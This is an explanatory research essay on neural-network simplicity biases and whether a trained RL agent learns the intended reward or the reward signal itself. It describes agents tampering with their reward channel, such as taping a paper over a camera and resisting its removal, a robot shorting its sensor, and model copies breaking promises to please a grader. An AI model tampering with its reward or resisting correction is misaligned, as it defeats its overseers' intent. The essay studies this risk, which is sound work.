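# Which kind of simplicity neural network training favours, and what it implies for learned reward hypotheses

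## Two reward hypotheses that fit the same training data

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives observations of its surroundings and a number, the reward, that scores how well things are going. The designers arrange for the reward to rise when the agent does what they want. The agent has to learn from experience what raises the reward, and it then picks the actions it estimates will bring the most. In most current systems the agent is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

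A reward hypothesis is an agent's internal account of what its reward depends on. It differs from a "reward model", which is usually a separate network that developers train to score outputs. Experience constrains the hypothesis only through the situations that come up in training, and two very different hypotheses can fit all of them. Reward might depend on the state of the world that the designers meant to reward, or on the physical signal that reports that state to the agent. The difference matters once the agent can interfere with the signal.

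When two reward hypotheses both fit the training data, which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that also fits. People arguing about what a trained agent will pursue often assume that this bias favours short programs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) cites the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever for the view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate this preference, but adds that it is "not a given" that the underlying theory applies in practice. There are several rival accounts of the bias, and they may lead to different predictions about which reward hypothesis the agent learns.

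### The box and the camera

The standard example comes from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that this assumption removes every difficulty in measuring what people value, so any remaining problem has another source. To get the number into the computer that runs the agent, the designers point a camera at the box, use software to read the digits, and pass the result to the agent as its reward.

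After a while the agent has a record of past rewards to explain. On the world-state hypothesis, reward equals the number the box displays. On the signal hypothesis, reward equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen's terms are the "distal" and the "proximal" model, since the camera sits closer to the agent's own computation.) Suppose training consists of ordinary days with nothing between the box and the camera, and that one day somebody holds up a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens:

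| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | World-state hypothesis predicts | Signal hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day in training | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Another ordinary day | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Paper before the camera | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

More ordinary days add more rows like the top two, which never separate the hypotheses. The row with the paper separates them because the agent receives a reward of 1, and the world-state hypothesis predicts the wrong reward. The reward is 1 because the hardware passes on whatever the camera sees.

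The two hypotheses also lead to different behaviour here. An agent acting on the world-state hypothesis has no reason to use the paper, because it does nothing to improve the world. If the agent acts on the signal hypothesis instead, it can get full reward by taping up the paper, and it then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the paper down.

A signal hypothesis could locate the reward in several places besides the camera. The number sent down the wire after the software reads the digits would fit the record equally well, and so would the value in a particular memory cell. Telling these possibilities apart would take more precise tampering than using a sheet of paper. For most purposes, the camera can stand for all of them.

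An observation can refute the world-state hypothesis, as one does in the paper. But Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers, and "no observation can refute that". This is because every reward the agent gets arrives through the channel.

An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested a fix, which was roughly to hold up the paper during training and tell the agent that such rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the designers would also need a channel for telling the agent this. If the designers press a button whenever a reward is wrong, a revised signal hypothesis, on which reward equals what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button, fits the enlarged record perfectly. The revision makes the signal hypothesis a little more complicated and leaves the world-state hypothesis unchanged. Cohen allowed that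 many such changes might make the signal hypothesis so complex that an agent would never consider it, and he wanted people to investigate whether that is reasonable. If the fix works, it does so through the learner's bias toward simplicity, since the evidence still fits both hypotheses.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point precise with a theorem. Each state s of the environment has a true reward R(s), but the agent observes only C_s(R(s)), where C_s is a "corruption function" that may distort the true value. For any true reward function and any corruption, we can construct a second environment by replacing R(s) with 1 − R(s) and C_s with a function that sends x to C_s(1 − x). The agent gets exactly the same data in both environments, because C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)), even though good and bad have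 traded places. Over t steps its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so behaviour that earns more true reward in one earns correspondingly less in the other.

It follows that if nothing limits which reward functions and corruptions are possible, no policy does much better in the worst case than the worst policy. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for the environment it is actually in, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any policy can have. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The shower reward may be corrupt, but as far as the robot can tell, the reward for baking cakes could equally be the corrupt one.

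This is a stronger kind of ignorance than the one in the box example. In Everitt and colleagues' 2017 framework, even holding up the sheet of paper doesn't reveal the state's true reward, because a reading of 1 fits both "this state is worth 1" and "this state is worth 0.45 and the paper corrupts the reading". Cohen's agent only needs to learn what predicts the number it will receive, and the paper is enough to show that. The two analyses agree on what happens before anyone holds up a paper. Everitt and colleagues' positive results all depend on an added assumption that limits the corruption, for instance that the designers have secured certain states against it, and that assumption has to come from outside the reward data.

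### The assumption about the agent's bias

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue from six assumptions, four of which concern learning. As Cohen describes them on Hear This Idea, a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. It will plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes gathering information when that is worth what it gives up to do so. It will have no large bias against the signal hypothesis, and it will give up little by running experiments that separate the two hypotheses. Such an agent tries an experiment like the one with the paper, sees the world-state hypothesis fail, and then acts to control what the camera sees. The other two assumptions are that a rich enough set of actions probably contains a way to seize control of the channel, and that a very capable agent beats a less capable one in a contest over resources.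 These support the further conclusion that the result is a catastrophe for humanity, but they don't affect which hypothesis the agent learns.

The bias assumption is weaker than summaries can suggest. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a follow-up to the paper, assumes that such an agent probably lacks "a large inductive bias against" the goal concerned with the physical implementation of reward, in favour of the goal its designers want it to learn. Cohen states explicitly that this does not assume a bias towards the signal hypothesis, only that any bias against it is too small for the agent to rule it out before seeing evidence. An agent could consider the world-state hypothesis a hundred times more probable and still satisfy the assumption.

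How large the odds must be to deter the agent from testing depends on how far ahead it plans. In Cohen's example, an agent that thinks one hypothesis a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards should not bother with a test. For a rough calculation with longer horizons, let p be the probability the agent gives to the signal hypothesis, g the extra reward per step that control of the camera would bring if that hypothesis is right, H the number of steps the agent cares about, and c the reward it gives up by running the experiment. The experiment is worth running when p × g × H is greater than c. If c is about equal to g, the condition is that H exceeds 1/p. So odds of a million to one against the signal hypothesis will deter an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead, but not one that looks ten million steps ahead.

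Cohen gives two kinds of reason for the assumption. One is that an agent is being dogmatic if it dismisses, without evidence, a hypothesis that people would find reasonable, and dogmatism generally makes an agent less competent. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen puts this more gently, saying that an agent without strong innate convictions about "minor" details of the world should find both hypotheses plausible. But dogmatism reduces an agent's reward only where it leads to wrong predictions, and the two hypotheses make the same predictions throughout training. A learner could therefore be open-minded about everything that training tests and still dismiss one of these hypotheses without evidence.

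The other reason concerns how much each hypothesis has to specify, and Cohen concedes that the setting matters here. For an agent that has only ever played chess, "the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving planet Earth, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen expects a huge bias towards the world-state hypothesis in that case, so the assumption fails. An agent that does economically useful work in the real world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen put a 25% chance on the assumption failing for at least 35% of the extremely advanced agents considered, and 3% on its failing for at least 90% of them, and described the essay's figures as deliberately optimistic. The assumption is tested in a later section against what an idealised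 prior can predict.

Cohen's agent weighs both hypotheses and then experiments, but training may leave a network with only one hypothesis, built into its weights. If the designers stop training before anyone holds up a paper, no later reward corrects the network, so its bias alone determines which hypothesis it keeps.

All of this assumes that the network forms a reward hypothesis, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all. Their experiments do show that some networks act on beliefs about what earns reward. They took a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and trained copies of it further on synthetic documents about the grader, the automated process that scores outputs. Copies that had learned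 that the grader rewards finishing the task broke an explicit promise in order to finish it 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies that had learned that it rewards honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

### Why data alone cannot choose

A prior is the weight a hypothesis has before any data come in, and a posterior is its weight afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of two hypotheses equal their prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. On an ordinary day with the box and the camera, that ratio is exactly 1, so even ten million such days leave the odds unchanged.

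The paper changes the odds sharply. Suppose that under the world-state hypothesis, the chance of a misreading that produces this number is one in a thousand, while the signal hypothesis predicts the number with near certainty. One observation then multiplies the odds in favour of the signal hypothesis by about a thousand, and two independent observations multiply them by about a million.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner cannot do without a prior preference. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. If each of n inputs has k possible outputs, and the learner has observed the correct output for m of the inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions fit. At any input not yet observed, those functions divide equally among the k possible outputs.

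In one example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, maps 0 to 0, while x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19 also fits but maps 0 to 9. A learner that starts with equal weight on every function gives each possible output for an unseen input a probability of 1/19, the same as before it saw any data. Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because the same counting argument applies to predicting which problem comes next.

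In the box example, an input is a pair of numbers, one on the box and one in front of the camera. Training covers only pairs where the two numbers match.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

Simplicity is the usual candidate for a principled preference between hypotheses that fit the same data. Its best-known formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. The Solomonoff prior gives a program of length L bits a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight.

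Small differences in length therefore produce large differences in odds. If one reward hypothesis takes 20 bits more than the other, the prior odds against it are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. If the world-state hypothesis has a 20-bit advantage, two sightings of the paper, each favouring the other hypothesis by a thousand to one, would almost cancel it. Without those sightings, the advantage stays the same however long training lasts.

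No algorithm can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, and it does not account for how long a program takes to run (speed priors also penalise running time). Its dependence on the choice of computer is a bigger problem here. Switching to a different universal computer can change a program's length by as much as the length of an interpreter between the two, which may be far more than 20 bits, so a gap that favours one hypothesis on one machine could vanish or reverse on another. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior amounts to preferring simplicity in some suitable code. They address this by measuring length relative to the information a learner already has.

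Which reward hypothesis has the shorter description is also disputed. In Cohen's chess player example, the world-state hypothesis is much shorter, but for an agent that already models cameras and computers, the difference might be slight or reversed. Later sections therefore treat both the sign and the size of the difference in bits as unknown.

### How training settles on one set of weights

Developers train a neural network without giving it a list of hypotheses or a prior over them. They choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data (in reinforcement learning, it falls as expected reward rises). They start the weights at random values and apply gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest and takes a small step the opposite way. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w),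 where w is the weights, L(w) is the loss and η is the step size.

A large network usually has many weight settings that fit its training data about equally well. The one it reaches depends on its architecture, its random starting point and the details of the training steps. A common measure of a setting's size is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, making the update (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w), where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. This pushes training towards settings with a small norm.

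Suppose one setting of the weights encodes the world-state hypothesis and another encodes the signal hypothesis, and both reach the lowest possible loss on ordinary days. The gradient of the loss is then zero at both, so which one training reaches depends on the route from the starting weights and, if the developers use it, on weight decay.

That procedure doesn't use program length, but some researchers argue that training still favours short programs. Others hold that it favours functions that many different weight settings compute, or computations that are small or fast, or smooth functions whose output rarely changes when a single input does. Still others think the outcome depends mostly on what gradient descent can reach from a typical starting point in feasible time. The following sections score the box and the camera under each view, starting with short programs.

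## The view that training favours short programs

The case for this view starts with untrained networks. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than it would be if every function it can compute were equally likely. If training works roughly like drawing random weights until a set of them fits the data, which the next section examines, then a trained network has the same bias.

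A theorem Leonid Levin proved in 1974 shows why random choices might favour short programs. Suppose a universal computer runs programs made of random bits. The probability that it outputs a string x is 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, up to a constant factor that depends on the computer but not on x. A short program is more likely to occur by chance than a long one, so strings with short programs appear more often. These probabilities are the weights of the Solomonoff prior, and they arise without anyone building in a preference for simplicity.

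### Networks with random weights

A network's weights are not a program for a universal computer, so Levin's theorem does not apply to them directly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, rely on a weaker version that covers many other ways of turning random inputs into outputs:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

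Here P(f) is the probability that random weights make the network compute the function f, K̃(f) is a computable stand-in for K(f), and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. The bound applies when the rule that turns weights into functions has a short description and many weight settings give the same function. It is only an upper limit, so a complicated function must be improbable, but a simple one may be too. It also doesn't prove that a network has a bias, only what form a bias would take, so Valle Pérez and colleagues went on to measure one.

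Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network that takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives a single output of 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 128 output bits describe each function completely, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units and can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

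Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fit a law that gives the r-th most common function a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common one accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. Extended to every function, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because only the top ten orders or so can be observed with ten billion draws.

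They measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of file-compression methods and roughly counts how many new patterns appear as a string is read from left to right. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference. The pattern also held for other measures of simplicity, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression that computes the function. A convolutional network labelling 1,000 photographs showed a similar correlation when they measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between its labels are packed.

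These results show a correlation between simplicity and probability in networks that generalise well. To show that the simplicity bias causes the good generalisation, researchers need to change the bias while keeping everything else the same. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks whose units apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. In a deep tanh network, the scale of the random weights, σ_w, determines what happens to two similar inputs as they pass through the layers. When σ_w is small, the network is in the "ordered" regime and the inputs become more alike. When σ_w is large, it is in the "chaotic" regime and small differences grow until the two outputs are unrelated. The border lies at σ_w = 1 when the units have no bias terms. Mingard and colleagues prove in a supplement that in the chaotic regime, in the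 limit of infinite depth and weight scale, all functions become equally likely, so the network has no bias towards simplicity.

They sampled 100 million weight settings for ten-layer networks at scales from 1 to 8, again with seven binary inputs. The simplicity bias weakened as the scale rose. How much this matters depends on how many functions there are at each level of complexity K, a number that grows roughly as 2^K. If each function has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level gets about the same total weight. The networks at scale 1 showed nearly this even spread.

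At scale 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that random weights mostly produced them. Complex functions can dominate even when the prior falls almost fast enough to offset their numbers. Under a prior of 2^(−0.9K), for example, functions of complexity 120 would together be about a thousand times as probable as those of complexity 20.

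Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked uniformly among them did no better than chance on the test half. The networks at scale 1 made far fewer errors than those at scale 8 when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. In another test, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the networks at scale 1 never learned a function with complexity above about 70, and those at scale 8 never learned one below that level. Raising the scale also made networks generalise worse on handwritten digits and small photographs.

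An anonymous referee objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs in practice. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results, and that their small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily be made to overfit. This answers the concern about width well, but it gives less reason to think that seven-bit functions are a good guide to what a large agent learns from camera images.

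Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to why networks generalise at all, given how many bad solutions fit the training data. They treat what makes one good network better than another as a separate question, and suspect that much of the progress in systems like GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure adds. The choice between the two reward hypotheses is closer to this second question. Both are very simple compared with the vast majority of functions that fit the same rewards, so a bias strong enough to eliminate that majority might do little to determine which of the two the network learns.

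### Language models and unfamiliar data

The same pattern appears in language models. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on number sequences built from small formulas, which combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity was defined as the length in bits of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability the models gave a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, at a rate not far from that of the Solomonoff prior. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller ones did.

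GPT-3 might have learned this from its training text, which contains many regular sequences. So Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random weights. They had these copies generate binary sequences of length ten and scored each sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The copies were exponentially more likely to generate sequences with shorter blocks. Pretrained copies of GPT-2 showed this bias more strongly, so training on text adds to a bias that is already present.

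Both tests measure which sequences a model tends to produce, not which of two internal solutions training will select. A model could favour repetitive text without favouring the shorter of two reward hypotheses.

Another of their experiments concerns learning directly. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. Developers design these networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, and nothing of the kind holds in the tables. The networks predicted well anyway, and Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a preference for simple solutions. Their argument uses a bound on how often a solution h will be wrong on new examples. With probability at least 1 − ε,

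error on new examples ≤ error in training + √[(K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and K(h) is the length of the shortest self-contained program for h. In these experiments the bound came close to the error rates they measured.

Suppose a reward hypothesis for the box and the camera takes 10,000 bits and fits a million training examples perfectly. With ε at 1%, the bound guarantees that it will be wrong on fewer than 6% of new examples. But the guarantee covers only examples from the same source as the training data, which does not include someone holding a paper in front of the lens. The world-state and signal hypotheses both satisfy the bound, so a network's accuracy on new examples from that source cannot show which of them it has learned.

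*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to teach networks a bias towards short programs. The researchers ran random programs on a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and trained networks to predict the programs' output. Sequences that short programs can produce are common in such data, so a network that predicts it well has to behave somewhat like Solomonoff's ideal predictor. The results suggest that networks can learn general strategies of this kind, which is good evidence that they can represent something like the Solomonoff prior. However, the bias comes from the training data, so we can infer little from the results about what a network trained on rewards from a camera would favour by itself.

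### A theorem about the smallest weights

All the evidence so far relies on approximations to program length. Only *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a result about Kolmogorov complexity itself. The result applies to a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly on a working memory that grows by one slot each time. Such a network can run any program. Its weights are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum.

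Let N(f) be the smallest sum of squared weights with which any such network computes the function f, divided by δ². Musat proves that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. (The theorem also covers sums of other powers of the weights, but ordinary weight decay keeps the sum of squares small.) The logarithm arises because a weight with a fixed set of possible values can store only a few bits in its value. Most of the information lies in which weights are nonzero, and specifying one position among N takes about log₂ N bits. A network with N nonzero weights can therefore hold about N log₂ N bits, so a program of K bits needs about K / log₂ K nonzero weights.

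The proof has two halves. The first turns a network with small weights into a short program:

1. Each nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a sum of N has at most N nonzero weights.
2. Remove every unit that receives only zero weights. This leaves at most about N units, so every table of weights has at most about N rows and N columns.
3. For each row, record how many weights are nonzero. All the rows together take a number of bits proportional to N.
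4. For each nonzero weight, record its column, which takes log₂ N bits, and its value, which takes a number of bits that averages out to a constant.
5. Add a program of fixed length that reads this description and runs the network.

The total is N log₂ N bits plus a term proportional to N. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so it can't be larger than this total, and N therefore can't be much smaller than K(f) / log₂ K(f).

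The second half of the proof turns a short program into a network with small weights. It encodes a program of n bits in a b × b table, where b is about n / (log₂ n)². The table is zero except for k entries equal to δ. When k is about n / log₂ n, there are enough ways to place these entries to encode all n bits. A small circuit reads the table one entry at a time, using one pointer for the row and another for the column. The number of weights it needs is proportional to b, which is negligible next to k when n is large. Another part of the network, of fixed size, acts as a universal computer and runs the recovered program, using the network's working memory as its tape. The squared weights of the whole network sum to about n / log₂ n in the same units. Both halves give the same leading term, which proves the theorem.

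Musat concludes that a network trained with weight decay compresses the data almost as well as the single most probable function under a prior of 2^(−K), provided two conditions hold. Developers must set the strength of the weight penalty correctly for the difficulty of the task, and training must find the best possible balance between fitting the data and keeping weights small. Weight decay therefore gives the view a mechanism that developers use in practice.

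Musat attaches several conditions to this conclusion. It concerns the global optimum, the best possible solution, and does not address how the weights change during training or whether training reaches that optimum. The network must also be able to run any program. Standard networks cannot, because they perform a fixed number of steps for each output. For those, Musat refers to other work, including a result by Arthur Jacot that links small weights to small circuits, which a later section covers. A transformer that writes out intermediate reasoning and reads it back can also run any program in principle, and Musat expects the theorem to hold for most designs with this ability.

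Another difficulty is that the theorem compares the best networks for different functions, whereas a prior has to assign a probability to every function. Musat looked for a matching result about priors and found a partly negative one. Suppose we draw each network weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with a small weight norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every sampled network never produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still give a sensible prior over programs. A prior that falls exponentially with N(f) doesn't work either, because there are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K and the logarithm makes the prior's values shrink too slowly for their sum to stay finite.

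Mingard and colleagues found a prior close to 2^(−K) in small networks with a fixed number of steps. Musat found no such prior in the networks whose smallest weights track K. Nobody has shown both properties in the same network.

### Whether the bias is really about program length

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior favours simplicity in some suitable code. This holds for every predictor, since the code only has to give short descriptions to the sequences to which the predictor assigns high probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues on these grounds that saying networks favour simplicity rules out nothing unless one specifies which kind.

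The same goes for the statement that networks approximate Solomonoff's ideal. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation under which the predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal. The ideal predictor is special because it eventually predicts well on every sequence that a computer could generate, and no computable approximation has that property. This considerably weakens Sutskever's suggestion that networks generalise because they approximate the ideal.

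This criticism weakens the interpretation more than the experiments. Researchers developed Lempel-Ziv complexity long before these experiments, without neural networks in mind, and it could have turned out to be unrelated to what random weights produce. It also distinguishes the networks at scale 1, which generalise, from those at scale 8, which don't. The two sides disagree less about this evidence than about how to describe it. Sterkenburg accepts that the match with a common compression method is interesting and possibly significant, but thinks that calling it a proxy for "the" universal prior adds nothing useful. In their supplement, Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that any string can be made arbitrarily simple by choosing a suitable machine, and they claim only a "qualitative similarity" between networks and Solomonoff's method.

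The dependence on a machine is a more practical problem for anyone trying to predict a reward hypothesis. When strings are very long, an interpreter that translates between two universal machines adds little length per bit. But Sterkenburg points out that for a single fixed string, the difference in complexity can be "literally anything", depending on which machines we choose. The functions in the Boolean experiments are strings of only 128 bits, and an interpreter between two ordinary programming languages can easily be longer than that. At this scale, a function's Kolmogorov complexity depends mostly on the machine, so the experiments had to use a specific measure like Lempel-Ziv.

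A bad choice of machine can also mislead an agent permanently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using a prior of Solomonoff's type. On some universal machines, the shortest programs describe a world where departing from a particular course of action, such as doing nothing, leads to zero reward forever. The agent therefore keeps to that course as long as it yields some reward, and never tests whether departing from it would really have that result.

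In the argument described earlier, Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent has no large bias against the signal hypothesis. A program-length prior doesn't guarantee this, because on some machines it could make the signal hypothesis, or the experiment with the paper, look so unpromising that the agent never investigates. One could try to avoid the problem by excluding such machines as contrived, but that requires saying what makes a machine reasonable. Sterkenburg observes that arguments of this kind look a lot like arguments for a particular inductive bias, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

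Another objection is that Lempel-Ziv complexity can't be used to distinguish a bias towards short programs from the biases that rival views propose. It detects repeated patterns and misses most other kinds of regularity. A program of a few lines can print the digits of pi indefinitely, but the digits contain no repetition that a Lempel-Ziv compressor could use, so their measured complexity is about as high as that of random digits. If random networks almost never produce strings like these, their bias is towards something narrower than short programs, and an experiment that scores functions by Lempel-Ziv complexity wouldn't reveal this. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the size of its Boolean expression and with how often its output changes when an input does. These properties are close to what training favours according to some rival views,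 so those views and the short-program view predict much the same graph.

One likely answer is that ordinary networks can't favour programs that take a long time to run, because they can't run them. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do limited computation for each input and so can't carry out many short algorithms. This answer keeps the claim that networks are biased towards simplicity, but it measures simplicity by running time as well as length, so the resulting prior is closer to a speed prior than to Solomonoff's.

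Functions that have a short program but a low probability are more informative. Mingard and colleagues report one in a smaller setting, where a function has five binary inputs and is described by its 32 output bits. The string that repeats 1001 eight times has low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a very short program computes it by outputting 1 when the last two inputs are equal, yet it never appeared in 100 million random draws. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd, also has a very short program, and trained networks could do worse on it than random guessing. Mingard and colleagues argue that simple functions with low probability make up only a small part of the total. That is consistent with the one-sided bound, but it doesn't help much when comparing two particular functions, since either could be an exception.

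Evidence on regularisers, the penalties developers add to training to discourage complicated solutions, casts doubt on the link with weight decay. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The networks could represent the rule exactly, but training failed to find the exact solution, both with the standard penalties on the size of the weights and with no penalty. Even when a network started at the exact solution, training moved it away. When the researchers replaced the penalty with the length in bits of a description of the network, the exact solution ranked above the approximations.

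If weight decay favoured short programs in practice, it should have protected these solutions. Musat's theorem doesn't conflict with the finding, because it assumes conditions that the experiments didn't meet. In Musat's networks the smallest nonzero weight has a fixed size, so the only way to reduce its penalty is to remove it, and the total penalty is in effect a count of the nonzero weights. In a network with finely adjustable weights, the penalty can keep shrinking a weight without making its description any shorter. A squared penalty is also 10,000 times as large for a weight of 100 as for a weight of 1, although the larger weight takes only a few more bits to write down. An exact solution that needs a few large weights can therefore have a larger penalty than an approximation with many small ones. Low-precision weights bring real networks somewhat closer to Musat's assumptions, but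 the theorem would still apply only to the best solution available, not the one that training finds.

### The box and the camera under this view

A simplified version of the example shows what the random-weight experiments imply. Suppose one binary input gives the number the camera records, another gives the number on the box, and the two always match in training. The signal hypothesis copies the first input and the world-state hypothesis copies the second. If the designers draw the weights on both inputs from the same distribution, swapping the inputs changes nothing, so random weights produce the two functions with the same probability. The bias towards simplicity eliminates nearly all the other functions that fit the training data, but it doesn't favour either of these two.

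A preference appears only when one of the two numbers is harder to extract from what the agent observes. If the agent receives the camera's picture, it can read the number in view directly. To get the number on the box, it must notice that a paper is in the way and work out what is behind it, which suggests that the signal hypothesis has the shorter program. But an agent that already tracks hidden objects for other purposes can reuse that ability without making the program much longer. None of the studies above measured the two program lengths for a real agent.

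Suppose the world-state hypothesis takes 10,000 bits on one universal machine and the signal hypothesis takes 10,020. Suppose also that a second machine has a built-in routine for reading sensors, which shortens the signal hypothesis by 50 bits but doesn't change the length of the world-state hypothesis. The weight norms in the last row come from putting the lengths on the first machine into Musat's formula.

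| Measure | World-state hypothesis | Signal hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, first machine | 10,000 bits | 10,020 bits | World-state favoured by about a million to one |
| Program length, second machine | 10,000 bits | 9,970 bits | Signal favoured by about a billion to one |
| Smallest weight norm, K / log₂ K | 752.6 | 753.9 | Gap of 1.3, too small for the theorem to guarantee |

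The first two rows follow directly from the Solomonoff prior. In both, the prior overwhelmingly favours one hypothesis, and a 50-bit change in the machine, tiny by the standards of real programming languages, reverses which one it favours.

The last row is an inference from Musat's formula that the paper doesn't make. Musat proves that the ratio between the true smallest norm and K / log₂ K approaches 1, but not how close they are for a program of any given size. At 10,000 bits, an error of 1% would be about 7.5, more than five times the gap between the two hypotheses. The table of weights in Musat's proof also doesn't work at this size, because it would have 57 rows and 57 columns, and 3,249 entries that are each either zero or δ can't encode 10,000 bits. At about a million bits the table does work, but it needs roughly seven times as many nonzero entries as the formula's leading term suggests.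 A more efficient construction may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

The problem remains for larger programs, because the theorem allows an error that shrinks as a fraction of the norm but grows in absolute terms. For example, it allows an error of one part in log₂ K. For a program of a billion bits, that would be more than a million units, while a 20-bit difference in program length would change the formula's value by only about 0.6. So even if training always found the smallest possible weights, we could not use the theorem to predict which of two reward hypotheses with nearly equal program lengths training would favour.

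## The view that training favours functions with many equivalent parameter settings

A network can compute the same function, or nearly the same one, with many different settings of its weights. The function's parameter volume is the share of all possible settings that produce it or come close. The random-weight experiments described above estimated this volume, because the larger a function's volume, the more often random weights produce it. Volume depends on the network's design and the range of its weights, but defining it doesn't require choosing a universal computer.

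On this view, training resembles drawing weight settings at random until one gets every training example right. The probability of learning a particular function that fits the examples is then its volume divided by the total volume of all the functions that fit. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if each function's prior is its volume. If the world-state hypothesis has three times the volume of the signal hypothesis and nothing else fits, the probability of learning the world-state hypothesis is three in four.

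Guessing parameters at random is far too slow for a network of any useful size, so developers use gradient descent. There is good evidence that simple functions tend to take up more volume in parameter space than complex ones, but researchers disagree about whether gradient descent finds functions in proportion to their volume.

### How unused parts add volume

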